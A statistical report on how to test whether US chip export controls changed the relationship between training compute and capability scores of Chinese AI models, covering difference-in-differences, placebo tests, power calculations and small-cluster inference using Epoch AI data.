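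In the larger sample, the developer effects also control only partly for differences between developers. The ten named developers account for 122 of the 809 models. The other 687 share the three group effects, so the intercept for "small other developers" covers many organisations, whose mix can change between periods. If the weaker ones stop releasing models, the period effect rises even if no developer's methods have improved.

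Many of these models are adapted from another developer's base model. Mertens and colleagues trace 770 leaderboard models to 211 base models and assign each adaptation the token count of its base. The leaderboard dates each model by its upload, so a company that adapts a 2023 base model in 2024 adds a 2024 observation with 2023 training compute. This makes any break harder to detect. Models that different companies adapt from the same base also share its strengths and weaknesses, and clustering by developer does not account for this.

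Mertens and colleagues had too few models to let company effects vary over time, so they held them constant, and they note that changes within a company end up in the residuals. The residuals account for 47% of the variation in log-odds, and among the ten named developers, a model at the 90th percentile uses compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. A twofold level break at a single company would be hard to detect among differences of that size.

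### Developers and model families

An alternative is to give an intercept to each model family, a set of models that one developer trains with the same methods at several sizes. The approach comes from Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. They collected 77 base models from 21 families and reduced their benchmark results to a few underlying capabilities. They then related each capability to compute:

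capability = slope of the family × log(C) + level of the family

Within families, the straight line fitted well, with an R² above 0.9 for the main capability. In a single family this is weaker evidence than it looks, because three unrelated points reach that value about one time in five. But chance is much less likely to produce such good fits across a wide range of families.

Since both the slope and the level can differ between families, no single factor describes how much more efficient one family is than another. Ruan and colleagues instead ask how much compute a reference family, Llama 2, would need to match a given model. Suppose a Llama 2 model with 10²⁴ FLOP has log-odds of −0.5 on some benchmark, and each tenfold increase in compute adds 0.8. A rival with log-odds of 0.3 then matches a Llama 2 model with 10²⁵ FLOP. If the rival used 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, Llama 2 would need five times as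 much compute to match it. This unit is useful for break tests because Llama 2 came out in July 2023 and changes in later models do not affect its line.

Later work has mostly simplified the model. In *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025) argue that a separate slope for every family on every benchmark is hard to interpret and predicts badly. They instead give each family its own level but a shared slope. They treat the levels as random draws from a normal distribution, which reduces the data needed but assumes that efficient families do not systematically use more compute. Their estimates become reliable as the number of families grows, even if each family contains only a few models, so a break test gains more from adding a new family than from adding another model size to an existing one. *Sloth* (2024) finds that for some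 benchmarks even a single level for all families predicts nearly as well.

The doubt about what the late 2023 jump measures also applies to a family's level. Before the extra training, Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 family clearly outperformed Llama 2 at equal compute, and the Pythia models, from the non-profit EleutherAI, did no better than guessing. Afterwards, all three families followed nearly the same line. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that test preparation may be the main source of the efficiency differences that Ruan and colleagues describe.

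In a break test, the main difference between developer and family effects is which models can be used to detect a level break. The table covers the case where other data already account for worldwide progress.

| One developer's models | Slope | Level break, developer effects | Level break, family effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| One family, three sizes, all released on one day | yes | no | no |
| One family before the date and another after it | yes | yes | no |
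| One family with sizes released on both sides | yes | yes | yes |

A family released all at once is ideal for measuring the slope, because its models differ in compute and little else. But family effects absorb any change between generations, including a level break, and because developers usually release a family within a few weeks, almost no variation is left within families to estimate the break. Developer effects keep the comparison between generations, but the estimated break then includes every other difference between them.

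A slope break is easier to estimate with family effects, because the analyst can measure the slope within each family and compare families from before and after the date. The comparison is most convincing when the same developers released families in both periods. Otherwise, a change in which developers release families could alter the average slope.

### Changes in the sample that look like a break

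Mertens and colleagues also split the 122 models from the named developers at their median compute. Each tenfold increase in compute adds 1.096 to the log-odds among the smaller 61 models (standard error 0.240), but only 0.467 among the larger 61 (standard error 0.116). If the two estimates were independent, the difference would be about 2.4 standard errors. Some of it may come from the uncertain compute figures for large proprietary models, which can flatten a slope. But if returns are lower for larger models, the relationship is curved, and a straight line fitted to the whole sample misses this.

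A curve that never moves can then produce a slope break. Suppose the slope is 1.096 below 10²⁴ FLOP and 0.467 above it, throughout. Before some date, developers release models spread evenly from 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP. Afterwards, their models are ten times larger:

| Range of training compute | Fitted slope |
|---|---|
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.10 |
| 10²³ to 10²⁵ FLOP | 0.78 |
| 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP | 0.47 |

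The fitted slope is 29% lower in the second range than in the first, about the same as the invented drop from ten to seven. With a large enough sample, a break test would decisively reject stability, even though every model lies exactly on the same curve as before.

Chip controls could create this pattern by themselves. If the controls kept Chinese developers in the lower compute ranges while American developers moved up, the Chinese slope would stay at 1.10 as the American slope fell. Chinese developers would seem to get increasingly better returns on compute than American developers, but only because they had stayed in the ranges where returns are higher for everyone.

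The estimated pace of shared progress is just as sensitive to which models are in the sample. For the last period, the smaller models' coefficients give a factor of 1.7 and the larger models' give 51. The estimate for the smaller models is very imprecise, but the break an analyst finds would depend heavily on which figure they subtracted from a developer's improvement.

Benchmark scores depend on the kind of model as well as its size. *Sloth* compares base models with versions tuned to follow instructions, and finds that tuning greatly improves instruction following, moderately lowers reasoning and has mixed effects on knowledge. If the share of tuned models rises after a certain date, the average score at a given level of compute rises or falls, depending on the benchmark.

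Analysts can reduce these problems by recording whether each model is tuned and by fitting a curve instead of a line. They can also compare periods only over the range of compute that both cover, as Zhang and colleagues did. This comparison discards the largest new models, which the chip controls were meant to prevent.

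## Comparing Chinese with other models to remove global algorithmic progress

A regression on Chinese models alone would attribute worldwide algorithmic progress to whatever else changed at the break date, including the chip controls. Researchers can measure that progress using models from developers that the controls did not restrict, then subtract it.

### How much progress adds

Estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely. In 2024, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated it at about threefold a year, meaning that developers needed about a third as much compute as the year before to reach the same performance. In December 2025, Ho and colleagues raised the estimate to about sixfold, with a very wide range.

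Catch-up comparisons, which pair a frontier model with a later model that matched it using less compute, give higher figures. By Epoch AI's estimates, GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and scored 125.8 on the ECI. DeepSeek-V2 came within 0.2 points of that score 14 months later with 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is a 21-fold reduction in compute, or about 14-fold a year. Because GPT-4's compute is uncertain, the annual figure ranges from about 6-fold to 27-fold.

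At ten ECI points per tenfold increase in compute, two years of progress add this much to a before-and-after comparison:

| Estimate | Saving per year | Saving over two years | ECI points over two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | 3x | 9x | 9.5 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6x | 36x | 15.6 |
| DeepSeek-V2 compared with GPT-4 | 14x | about 200x | 23 |

An analyst looking for a three-point break cannot simply subtract one of these figures from the Chinese improvement, because the threefold and sixfold estimates differ by six points over two years, twice the size of the break. The catch-up figure also comes from a Chinese model released after the controls began, so it may already include their effect.

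### The difference-in-differences regression

Difference-in-differences estimates the common progress from the same data as the break. It takes the change in Chinese scores at given compute and subtracts the change in a comparison group over the same period. Let K be 1 for Chinese models and 0 for others, let P be 1 for models released after the break date and 0 for earlier ones, and let x again be log₁₀(C) − 24. The regression is

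capability = a + bx + cP + dPx + eK + fKx + gKP + hKPx + error

The coefficients c and d capture changes in level and slope that every developer shared. Any differences between Chinese and other models that existed before the date go into e and f. That leaves g as the level break at 10²⁴ FLOP specific to China, and h as the slope break specific to China. Some invented numbers show the calculation:

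| Models | Score at 10²⁴ FLOP, before | After | Change | Slope before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 118 | 131 | +13 | 10 | 8 | −2 |
| Other | 120 | 136 | +16 | 10 | 9 | −1 |
| Chinese minus other | | | g = −3 | | | h = −1 |

Chinese models gained 13 points, three fewer than the comparison group. An analysis of the Chinese models alone would miss this shortfall.

Because the regression includes compute, through the terms in x, g measures only the break. Without those terms, g would be the total effect of the export controls, including the capability that developers lost by training with less compute. Both are worth estimating, since their difference shows how much of the effect came through compute.

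But compute is an awkward control because the chip rules changed it. If a shortage leaves only the most skilful Chinese developers able to train with 10²⁵ FLOP, Chinese models trained with that much compute will look better than before, even though no developer has improved. Developer effects remove this bias if each developer's skill is constant, but they do not help if a developer short of chips reserves its large runs for its most promising designs.

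The main assumption is that, without the controls, capability at a given level of compute would have risen equally in both groups. This may not hold, because several Chinese developers were new in 2023, and new organisations may improve quickly as they gain experience, with or without a chip shortage. A developer behind the frontier can also copy methods that the leaders had to discover. Both effects would increase g. Whether the assumption holds also depends on the capability scale, because two groups that rise equally in ECI points do not rise equally in minutes of time horizon.

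Analysts normally check the assumption against data from the years before the policy. If the two groups moved together then, it is more plausible that they would have kept doing so without the policy.

### No Chinese models from before the controls

The ECI has no Chinese scores from those years. Epoch AI extended the index back to December 2021 for its study of acceleration, but the earliest Chinese model in the extended table is Baichuan1-7B, released on 1 June 2023, almost eight months after the first chip rule. The nine models in the table from before October 2022 all come from American or British developers. Neither g nor h can be estimated from these data for a break at the first rule, because the table contains no Chinese models released before it.

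At least ten of the 49 models in Epoch AI's study of Chinese training compute date from before October 2021, because the study's search for a break required ten models on each side. Compute estimates are available for these older models, but benchmark scores are missing. An analyst could run current benchmarks on any of the models that are still obtainable.

The results would probably be imprecise, because modern tests are too hard for models that weak. OPT-1.3B, a small model that Meta released in May 2022, has an ECI score of 50 with an interval from 10 to 119. Even Chinchilla's interval is 27 points wide. A model trained mainly on Chinese text may also do badly on English questions for reasons unrelated to compute. Older benchmarks would suit the weak models better, but today's models score near the top of them. Connecting the two generations would require a few benchmarks of intermediate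 difficulty in both languages.

### A later date or unequal access to chips

A second option is to ignore the first rule, which left arithmetic speed unchanged, and test only the second. The second rule could not have affected releases before April 2024, so Chinese models released from June 2023 until then can serve as the earlier group. Ten of these models have scores. They come from four developers and were all released within a six-month period.

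The ten models also used much less training compute than those that followed, ranging from 1.6 × 10²² to 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP. Only two later Chinese models with scores fall in that range, and both are specialised for coding. One of them, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, used the same compute as Alibaba's general-purpose Qwen-14B and scored almost exactly the same a year later. That pair alone would suggest that Alibaba had made no progress, but the newer model was built for a different purpose.

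Matching each Chinese model with an American one of similar size and date reduces this problem. Alibaba and Meta both released open models throughout the period, and Epoch AI's table has enough of their scores and compute to calculate a small difference-in-differences by hand. The last column adjusts for the remaining difference in compute by counting ten points for each tenfold increase.

| Alibaba model | Score | Meta model | Score | Alibaba's lead at equal compute |
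|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B, September 2023 | 104.8 | Llama 2-7B, July 2023 | 94.6 | 9.4 |
| Qwen-14B, September 2023 | 111.8 | Llama 2-13B, July 2023 | 103.7 | 6.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, September 2024 | 129.3 | Llama 3.1-70B, July 2024 | 125.1 | 4.3 |
| Qwen3-235B, April 2025 | 139.4 | Llama 4 Scout, April 2025 | 129.8 | 8.8 |

Alibaba's average lead was 7.8 points in the two earlier pairs and 6.6 in the two later ones, so the estimate of g is −1.2. Choosing one pair from each period gives estimates from −5.1 to +2.6. The earlier scores have intervals 18 to 26 points wide, and Qwen3, unlike Llama 4 Scout, can reason at length before answering. The calculation therefore provides no evidence of a break in either direction. It does show that Alibaba's models were already scoring higher for their compute in September 2023, when Chinese companies could still buy the H800. A study that began in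 2024 might have attributed that lead to the second rule.

A third option is to compare Chinese developers with one another, which would cancel out anything that changed for all of China. If some developers had many more chips than others, the controls should have affected them less. This comparison requires knowing which chips each developer had.

Developers' code gives some clues about which chips they used. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) examined software that Tencent had published with its models. One communications library works only on Nvidia hardware, a 16-bit number format ruled out chips older than Nvidia's Ampere generation, and settings for direct transfers between chips pointed to data-centre products. This method could not distinguish a restricted A100 or H100 from a permitted H20. Tencent stated in its documentation that it had trained Hunyuan-Large on H20s,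 but it also reported using A100s and H100s for other projects, so a single label for its access to chips would be wrong for some of its models.

Access to chips was not random, either. A company with better engineers may also have more money and better connections, and so obtain more chips. If its models score higher, the comparison cannot separate the effect of hardware from the effect of skill.

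### Spillovers between countries

Difference-in-differences assumes that the controls did not affect the comparison group. AI developers read each other's papers and download each other's models, so this assumption is doubtful too.

Suppose a chip shortage leads Chinese developers to find methods that raise capability by four points at a given level of compute. After they publish the methods, developers elsewhere soon gain three points. The regression would attribute those three points to worldwide progress and estimate a break of only one point, even though the controls had raised capability everywhere. The test therefore underestimates an upward break most when the new methods are also useful to developers elsewhere.

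*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) found many links between AI development in China and the United States. Developers in both countries took up new open models at similar rates right after release, though growth levelled off sooner in the United States. Researchers at American companies also used Chinese models in their papers. American patents almost never mentioned these models, which Jin and colleagues attribute partly to legal caution. Citations and downloads do not measure how much capability passed between the two countries, so they cannot be used to correct the estimate.

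Chinese developers also adopt methods from elsewhere. If the delay in adopting them is constant, these methods are part of the common progress and cause no bias. If the delay shortens after the break date, Chinese models gain on the comparison group and the regression shows an upward break unrelated to chips.

Some models belong partly to both groups. DeepSeek built R1-Distill-Llama-70B by training Meta's Llama 70B further on outputs from DeepSeek's R1. Epoch AI lists the model as Chinese, though most of the compute behind it was Meta's. Counting only DeepSeek's extra training would make it look extraordinarily efficient. Researchers can easily remove such hybrids if developers disclose them, but they can't remove models secretly trained on a rival's outputs.

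### Choosing a comparison group

Comparing Chinese models with American frontier models confounds country with openness. Epoch AI observes that nearly all leading Chinese models have open weights while the frontier American ones are closed, and that the gap between the countries closely resembles the gap between open and closed models. If closed developers began keeping more of their methods secret after 2023, open models everywhere would fall behind. In a regression that compares Chinese models with closed American ones, this lag would appear to be specific to China.

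The choice of comparison models matters a great deal. Three American models came out within six weeks of DeepSeek's R1. If scores rise ten points per tenfold increase in compute, then at equal compute R1 is 20 points ahead of xAI's Grok 3, 7 ahead of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and only 2 ahead of Microsoft's open Phi-4. Difference-in-differences cancels gaps of this size if they are constant, but not if the comparison group shifts from mostly models like Phi-4 before the break date to mostly models like Grok 3 after it.

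Open models from third countries avoid the contrast between open and closed models, but there are few of them. Epoch AI's table has both a score and a compute estimate for four French models, all from Mistral, and four from the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates. The United States later restricted chip exports to the Emirates too, so the Emirati models are an unrestricted comparison group only until then. An analyst could drop them from that point or treat them as a second restricted group, but only one Emirati model was released after the restriction took effect, so we would learn little from either approach.

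A mixed group of open models from Meta, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral is probably the best available comparison group. The analyst should also report the result with each developer left out in turn, because one company's bad year can move the average of such a small group.

### The gap between the United States and China

Commentators often judge the controls by how many months Chinese models trail American ones. To measure this, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese score on each day and finds how long ago the best American score was no higher, treating scores within one point as equal. From 2023 to December 2025, the gap averaged 7 months and ranged from 4 to 14.

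The longest gap ended in May 2024, when DeepSeek-V2 matched GPT-4 within the one-point tolerance. Without that tolerance, Chinese developers would not have matched GPT-4 until Qwen2.5-72B in September 2024, a gap of 18 months. By the end of 2025, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, released in April of that year.

The newest estimates follow the Chinese company Moonshot's announcement of Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), calculates a provisional ECI score of 155.5 for K3 from the first benchmark results. That score put the model 4.4 to 5.3 months behind the American frontier, or 6.1 months when measured between fitted trend lines. Epoch AI's September table lists the best Chinese score that July as 157, which would, if anything, make the gap slightly shorter. On an index from the company Artificial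 Analysis, which gives more than half its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, scaling01 found a gap of only 1.2 to 1.6 months.

These figures measure past gaps. Chinese developers may need longer to match today's best American model, and scaling01's trend lines project that matching Anthropic's Mythos Preview will take 11 months.

A seven-month lag behind the American frontier amounts to a larger gap in points since April 2024 than before, because the frontier has advanced faster. Seven months equaled about 4.8 points at the earlier pace and about 9.0 at the later one. In compute, this is equivalent to the gap growing from about three times to about eight times.

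Even a gap that was constant in points would not show what the controls did. Suppose Chinese models trail by nine points. The result fits several histories:

| Account | Gap without the controls | Lost through less compute | Gained at given compute | Observed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The controls had no effect | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| They cost compute and changed nothing else | 4 | 5 | 0 | 9 |
| They cost more compute, but scarcity raised efficiency | 4 | 8 | 3 | 9 |

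Only the last row contains a break in the compute-capability relationship. Choosing between the rows requires an estimate of how large the gap would have been without the controls, which the gap series alone cannot provide. Commentators who say the controls failed because the gap did not widen are assuming the first row, while those who say the controls worked because it did not close are assuming that China would otherwise have caught up.

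### Why Chinese models score high for their compute

Chinese models seem to get a lot of capability from their compute. Alibaba's Qwen3 reasoning model of July 2025 scored 145.3 with an estimated 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released 11 days later, used about the same compute and scored 139.6. The 5.7-point gap is equivalent to a nearly fourfold increase in compute, although the two scores' uncertainty intervals overlap slightly.

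One explanation is that a shortage of chips forced Chinese developers to become efficient. Gupta and colleagues make a similar argument using Tencent's Hunyuan-Large as an example. They say the H20 has three-quarters of the H100's performance, but it does arithmetic only about 15% as fast, so Tencent's achievement was, if anything, greater than they suggest.

Most of the techniques they describe, however, would not cause a break, because they raise C without changing the capability expected at a given C. Shorter number formats, splitting a model across many chips and faster transfers between chips all let a developer get more useful operations from the same hardware. The exception is the mixture-of-experts design, which can improve a model at a fixed level of compute. The techniques were not unique to China either. Gupta and colleagues point out that American university laboratories, also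 short of chips, rely on similar ones, and the shorter number format and the software for splitting models came from Google and Microsoft.

For broader evidence, Jin and colleagues tracked how often developers forked (copied to modify) software projects related to language models. Around major US policy events, weekly forks rose by 0.143 per project for projects associated with China and by 0.012 for those associated with the United States. The difference, 0.131, is a difference-in-differences estimate. The divergence was sharpest around export controls. After 2022, Chinese research also shifted towards saving compute.

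Jin and colleagues present this as an association, and they measure research activity rather than capability. The research areas that grew were more efficient fine-tuning, faster inference, compression and AI on small devices. These mostly reduce the resources needed to adapt or use a model after its main training run. A chip shortage may well have redirected Chinese research without changing the relationship between capability and training compute.

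Followers may achieve high capability per FLOP by copying what worked for leaders. They can do this whether or not they are short of chips, so followers with plenty of chips should also look efficient, and some do. Microsoft's Phi-4 matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet six months after Sonnet's release with about 1/29 of the compute. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored about the same as Alibaba's April 2025 model three months later, using nearly the same compute. Restricted access to chips was clearly not necessary for high capability per FLOP, though it may have contributed.

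**Distillation.** According to scaling01, Anthropic has repeatedly traced attempts to distil its models to Chinese companies, but nobody outside those companies knows how much they gained. Even using a stronger model only to grade a weaker model's answers transfers some of the stronger model's ability. To estimate when large-scale distillation began, scaling01 looked for an unusual acceleration in Chinese scores on the Artificial Analysis index and found one beginning between August and October 2025. scaling01 rightly does not consider this a good estimate, because every explanation on this list could produce such an acceleration.

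Developers may target the benchmarks that customers see. Moonshot published Kimi K3's results on 35 benchmarks, none of them a demanding mathematics test, and the model beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30. When Epoch AI tested K3 on its FrontierMath benchmark, the model scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. The shorter gap on the Artificial Analysis index is also consistent with benchmark targeting. It could equally reflect a real specialisation in coding and agents, which would be useful even if it did not carry over to mathematics.

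Successful laboratories are also more visible. If ten Chinese companies try different methods and two succeed, most of the models studied will come from those two, which can make the whole country look more efficient than it is.

The explanations can all be true at once, but they predict different patterns:

| Explanation | Which developers should gain most | When | On which benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
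| Scarcity | those with the fewest chips | after the shortage begins, slowing when chips arrive | all |
| Learning from leaders | any that trail the frontier | some months after each leading release | all |
| Distillation | those with access to a stronger model's outputs | while access lasts | those on which the stronger model does well |
| Benchmark targeting | those that compete on published scores | once a benchmark becomes popular | public ones, with little gain on new or private tests |

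Deliveries of H200s could help distinguish the first row from the second. If scarcity drove efficiency, Chinese developers that receive many chips should then improve no faster than comparable followers abroad. They would keep the methods they already had, so their efficiency relative to that group should level off rather than fall.

### Placebo tests and event studies

A placebo test repeats the analysis on data the policy could not have affected. If a break appears there too, the original result is less credible.

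A placebo date is one before the controls could have affected releases. For the second rule, an analyst could pretend that the break came in October 2023 and use only models from before April 2024. A large estimate would suggest that Chinese and other models were already diverging. But with only ten Chinese models in the sample, a small and imprecise estimate would be weak evidence that they were not. The first rule can't be tested this way because the ECI lacks the Chinese models needed to try any earlier date.

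A placebo test can also pretend that the controls hit another country, such as France, and check whether its estimate is as large as China's. Only China, the United States, France and the United Arab Emirates have models with scores and compute data from both before and after April 2024. With only four countries, China's estimate would have a one-in-four chance of being the largest even if the controls had no effect.

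Treating individual developers as placebos gives more comparisons. Each row below takes one developer's models from before and after April 2024, about a year apart, and subtracts ten points for every tenfold increase in compute:

| Developer | Earlier model | Later model | Change at equal compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemma 7B | Gemma 3 27B | +11.6 |
| Microsoft | Phi-2 | Phi-4 | +9.1 |
| Technology Innovation Institute | Falcon-40B | Falcon 2 11B | +4.3 |
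| Alibaba | Qwen-14B | Qwen2.5-72B | +2.5 |
| Meta | Llama 2-70B | Llama 3.1-70B | +1.6 |
| Mistral | Mixtral 8x7B | Mistral Large 2 | −4.1 |

Alibaba's change is in the middle and does not stand out, since developers outside China differ from one another by up to 16 points. The figures also depend on the assumed slope, because Alibaba's later model used 31 times as much compute as its earlier one. With a slope of seven instead of ten, Alibaba's gain would be 7.0 points.

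A formal test would compare the average change for the Chinese developers with the average for every other pair of developers. Seven developers outside China and two in China, Alibaba and DeepSeek, have suitable models on both sides of the date. There are 36 ways to choose two developers from nine, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/36, or 0.028. The result would be significant at the 5% level only if the Chinese pair showed the most extreme change of all 36.

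An event study replaces the single before-and-after comparison with a separate estimate for each quarter. The regression includes period and developer effects, plus a term for Chinese models in every quarter except one, which serves as the reference. Each estimate measures how much the capability gap between Chinese and other models at equal compute differs from the gap in the reference quarter. The estimates should stay near zero before the policy. After it, a sudden break would appear as a step in the plotted estimates, while a slowly tightening shortage would appear as a slope. A method that began in China and then spread abroad would appear as a rise that fades.

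The plot would lack a good reference quarter for the second rule. The natural choice is the first quarter of 2024, the last before the rule could have affected releases, but the ECI has no Chinese model from that quarter. The quarter before has five, but three are versions of DeepSeek Coder, a model specialised for programming. The largest version scored 92.8 with 4.0 × 10²³ FLOP of training compute, while 01-AI's general-purpose Yi-34B scored 117.3 with 6.1 × 10²³. If the reference quarter included the coding models, most later Chinese models would appear much more efficient by comparison. Excluding them would leave only two models, both from one company, as the reference. There would also be only five Chinese models from earlier quarters with which to check whether the two groups had been changing in parallel.

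## How large a break so few models could reveal

Chinese models with both a score and a compute estimate are more common after April 2024, when the second chip rule could first have affected releases. But most of these later models used nearly the same amount of compute, so they give almost no information about the compute slope.

### Eleven Chinese models

The figures below come from Epoch AI's data to December 2025 and cover general-purpose models only.

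| Model | Developer | Release | Compute (10²⁴ FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-72B | Alibaba | June 2024 | 3.0 | 125.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Alibaba | September 2024 | 7.8 | 129.3 |
| R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 4.0 | 139.3 |
| V3 (March version) | DeepSeek | March 2025 | 3.4 | 136.5 |
| Qwen3-235B (April version) | Alibaba | April 2025 | 4.8 | 139.4 |
| R1-0528 | DeepSeek | May 2025 | 4.0 | 141.8 |
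| Kimi K2 | Moonshot | July 2025 | 3.0 | 140.4 |
| Qwen3-235B (July version) | Alibaba | July 2025 | 4.8 | 145.3 |
| V3.1 | DeepSeek | August 2025 | 3.6 | 138.5 |
| Qwen3-Max | Alibaba | September 2025 | 15 | 145.3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot | November 2025 | 4.2 | 145.1 |

Regressing the score on log₁₀(C) gives the slopes below, in ECI points per tenfold increase in compute. The regressions were calculated for this report and treat the eleven models as independent.

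| Regression | Slope | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eleven models | 7.9 | 10.1 | −15 to 31 |
| Without Qwen3-Max | −2.5 | 18.4 | −45 to 40 |
| All eleven, with release date | 2.5 | 4.2 | −7 to 12 |
| Without Qwen3-Max, with release date | 3.7 | 7.8 | −15 to 22 |

The first slope is uncertain, even though it is close to the ten points assumed in earlier examples. Its interval includes both zero and thirty, and leaving out one model makes the slope negative.

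Ten of the eleven models used between 3.0 and 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and nine of those used no more than 4.8 × 10²⁴. At ten points per tenfold increase in compute, going from 3.0 to 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP adds only two points, while the scores of those nine models range from 125 to 145. Qwen3-Max accounts for 62% of the sample's variation in log compute, so the fitted line mainly connects that model to the average of the others. Epoch AI marks the compute estimate for Qwen3-Max as speculative.

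Adding release date to the fit reduces the scatter around the line from 6.6 points to 2.7. For the same compute, scores rise by 13.5 points a year, close to the 14 points a year that Epoch AI finds for frontier reasoning models. The remaining scatter has little to do with compute. R1 scores 4.3 points above the line and V3.1 scores 4.3 below it, although V3.1 used only 10% less compute.

The choice of models matters less than their similarity. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp also has both figures, and adding it changes the first slope to 6.7 and the slope with release date to 2.4. Epoch AI's later table, with data to June 2026, has both figures for five more models: DeepSeek-V3.2, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi K2.5, GLM-4.6 and GLM-4.7. Adding these five to the original eleven gives a slope of 2.3, and the standard error is still 3.6. This calculation mixes two editions of the index, whose scores for the same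 model can differ by about two points.

More releases may not help, because developers often don't disclose enough to estimate compute. The later table has scores for at least 13 Chinese models from 2026 but compute estimates for only two of those 13.

### The smallest detectable break

A standard error can be converted into the smallest effect that a test would usually detect. An effect exactly at the 5% threshold, 1.96 standard errors, has only an even chance of detection. For an 80% chance, the usual target, the true effect must be another 0.84 standard errors away:

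minimum detectable effect = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error = 2.8 × standard error

The multiplier is larger in small samples. The eleven-model regression that includes release date has eight residual degrees of freedom, so its multiplier is about 3.2 and its minimum detectable slope is about 13 points. If the true slope were 10 points, this regression would have only a 55% chance of detecting an effect of compute.

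Detecting a change in the slope is harder, because the analyst must estimate two slopes and subtract one from the other. All eleven models came out after April 2024, so there is no earlier group to compare them with. If there were one with the same spread of compute and the same scatter, the standard error of the difference would be √2 × 4.2, or 5.9, and the minimum detectable change would be about 17 points. The test would probably not detect even a fall in the slope from ten to zero.

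The H20 licence rule could have affected releases from September 2025. Only two of the eleven models, Qwen3-Max and Kimi K2 Thinking, fall after that date, and because a line through two points always fits perfectly, the fit would not be evidence of a new trend.

The number of models needed to detect a slope break depends heavily on how widely their compute varies. If half the models come from each side of the date, the approximate formula is

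minimum detectable slope break = 5.6 × scatter / (spread × √n)

Here spread is the standard deviation of log₁₀(C) and n is the total number of models. The table takes the scatter of 2.7 points from the regression with release date and asks how many models would reveal a fall in the slope from ten to seven:

| Distribution of training compute | Spread | Models needed |
|---|---|---|
| As in the sample without Qwen3-Max | 0.12 | about 1,900 |
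| As in the full sample | 0.20 | about 650 |
| Even over a 50-fold range | 0.49 | about 100 |
| Even over a 1,000-fold range | 0.87 | about 33 |

A few deliberately small models would therefore add more information than many new models of the usual size. The figures are optimistic because they assume that compute is unrelated to release date and that the relationship is linear over the whole range.

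Detecting a level break doesn't require a wide range of compute, but the break is easily confused with steady progress. If it comes halfway through a sample with regular releases, release date accounts for three-quarters of the variation in the before-and-after dummy, which doubles the standard error of the estimated break. Detecting a three-point level break then takes about 100 models with the same scatter. If the common trend has already been estimated from a large comparison group, about 25 Chinese models are enough, provided that their errors are independent.

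Mertens and colleagues have the same problem, though less severely because their sample is much larger. For their two estimated changes in slope, the minimum detectable changes are 0.47 and 0.54, or 74% and 84% of the first period's slope. If the slope had fallen by 30%, their test would have had about a one-in-five chance of detecting it in the middle period and a one-in-six chance in the last. The chances may be lower still if the standard errors for the slope changes don't allow for correlation within developers. Mertens and colleagues specify whether they do in the main regression table, but not in the table of slope changes.

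Low power also makes significant results misleading. In the last period, an estimated change must exceed 0.38 to be significant, which is almost twice the size of a true 30% fall. If a study happened to detect such a fall, its estimate would therefore be about twice the true size or more.

### Eleven models from three developers

All these calculations treat each model as a separate piece of evidence, but the eleven models in the Chinese sample come from about six large training runs. Alibaba made five of the models, DeepSeek four and Moonshot two. DeepSeek's V3, R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 all build on the same initial training run. The two versions of Qwen3-235B share another, and the two Kimi models share a third.

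Anything unusual about the V3 run, such as an especially good dataset, affects four rows. If models from the same developer have a correlation of 0.5, as in the earlier example, the eleven models estimate an average level only as precisely as about 4.6 independent models would, and a fifth DeepSeek model would add less information than the first model from a new developer.

New versions can still show some of what happens after the initial run. Alibaba's Qwen3 gained 5.9 points between April and July 2025, while Epoch AI's compute estimate stayed the same. But this gain reflects one developer's improved training methods, so it doesn't test how Chinese developers as a whole responded to a chip shortage.

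### Inference with two or three affected developers

With few developers, clustered standard errors are usually too small, so the test finds too many breaks. The wild cluster bootstrap, the sign-flipping method mentioned earlier, is meant to correct this. The analyst repeatedly flips the signs of each developer's errors at random, adds the errors back to the scores fitted without a break, and reruns the test. The p-value is the share of the resulting t-statistics that are at least as large in absolute value as the original one.

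Three developers allow only eight patterns of signs. Leaving every sign unchanged reproduces the real data, and reversing every sign gives a statistic of the same size with the opposite sign, so the p-value can never be below 2/8, or 0.25. Five developers lower the limit to 0.063, and getting below 0.05 takes at least six.

Adding comparison developers removes this limit, but the bootstrap is still unreliable if the controls affected only one or two developers in the sample. If the regression is fitted without a break, any real effect ends up in the affected developers' errors. The artificial samples then contain large errors for those same developers and produce large test statistics, so the bootstrap can fail to detect even a large break. Fitting the regression with the break included tends to make the bootstrap find a break that doesn't exist, because the fit absorbs the affected developers'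 noise and makes their errors look too small.

A permutation test, such as the comparison of developer pairs described in the previous section, avoids estimating the errors. It relies on the developers being comparable apart from the controls, and the number of possible groups limits the p-value:

| Affected developers | Comparison developers | Possible groups | Smallest p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
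| 1 | 7 | 8 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 19 | 20 | 0.050 |
| 2 | 7 | 36 | 0.028 |
| 3 | 7 | 120 | 0.008 |

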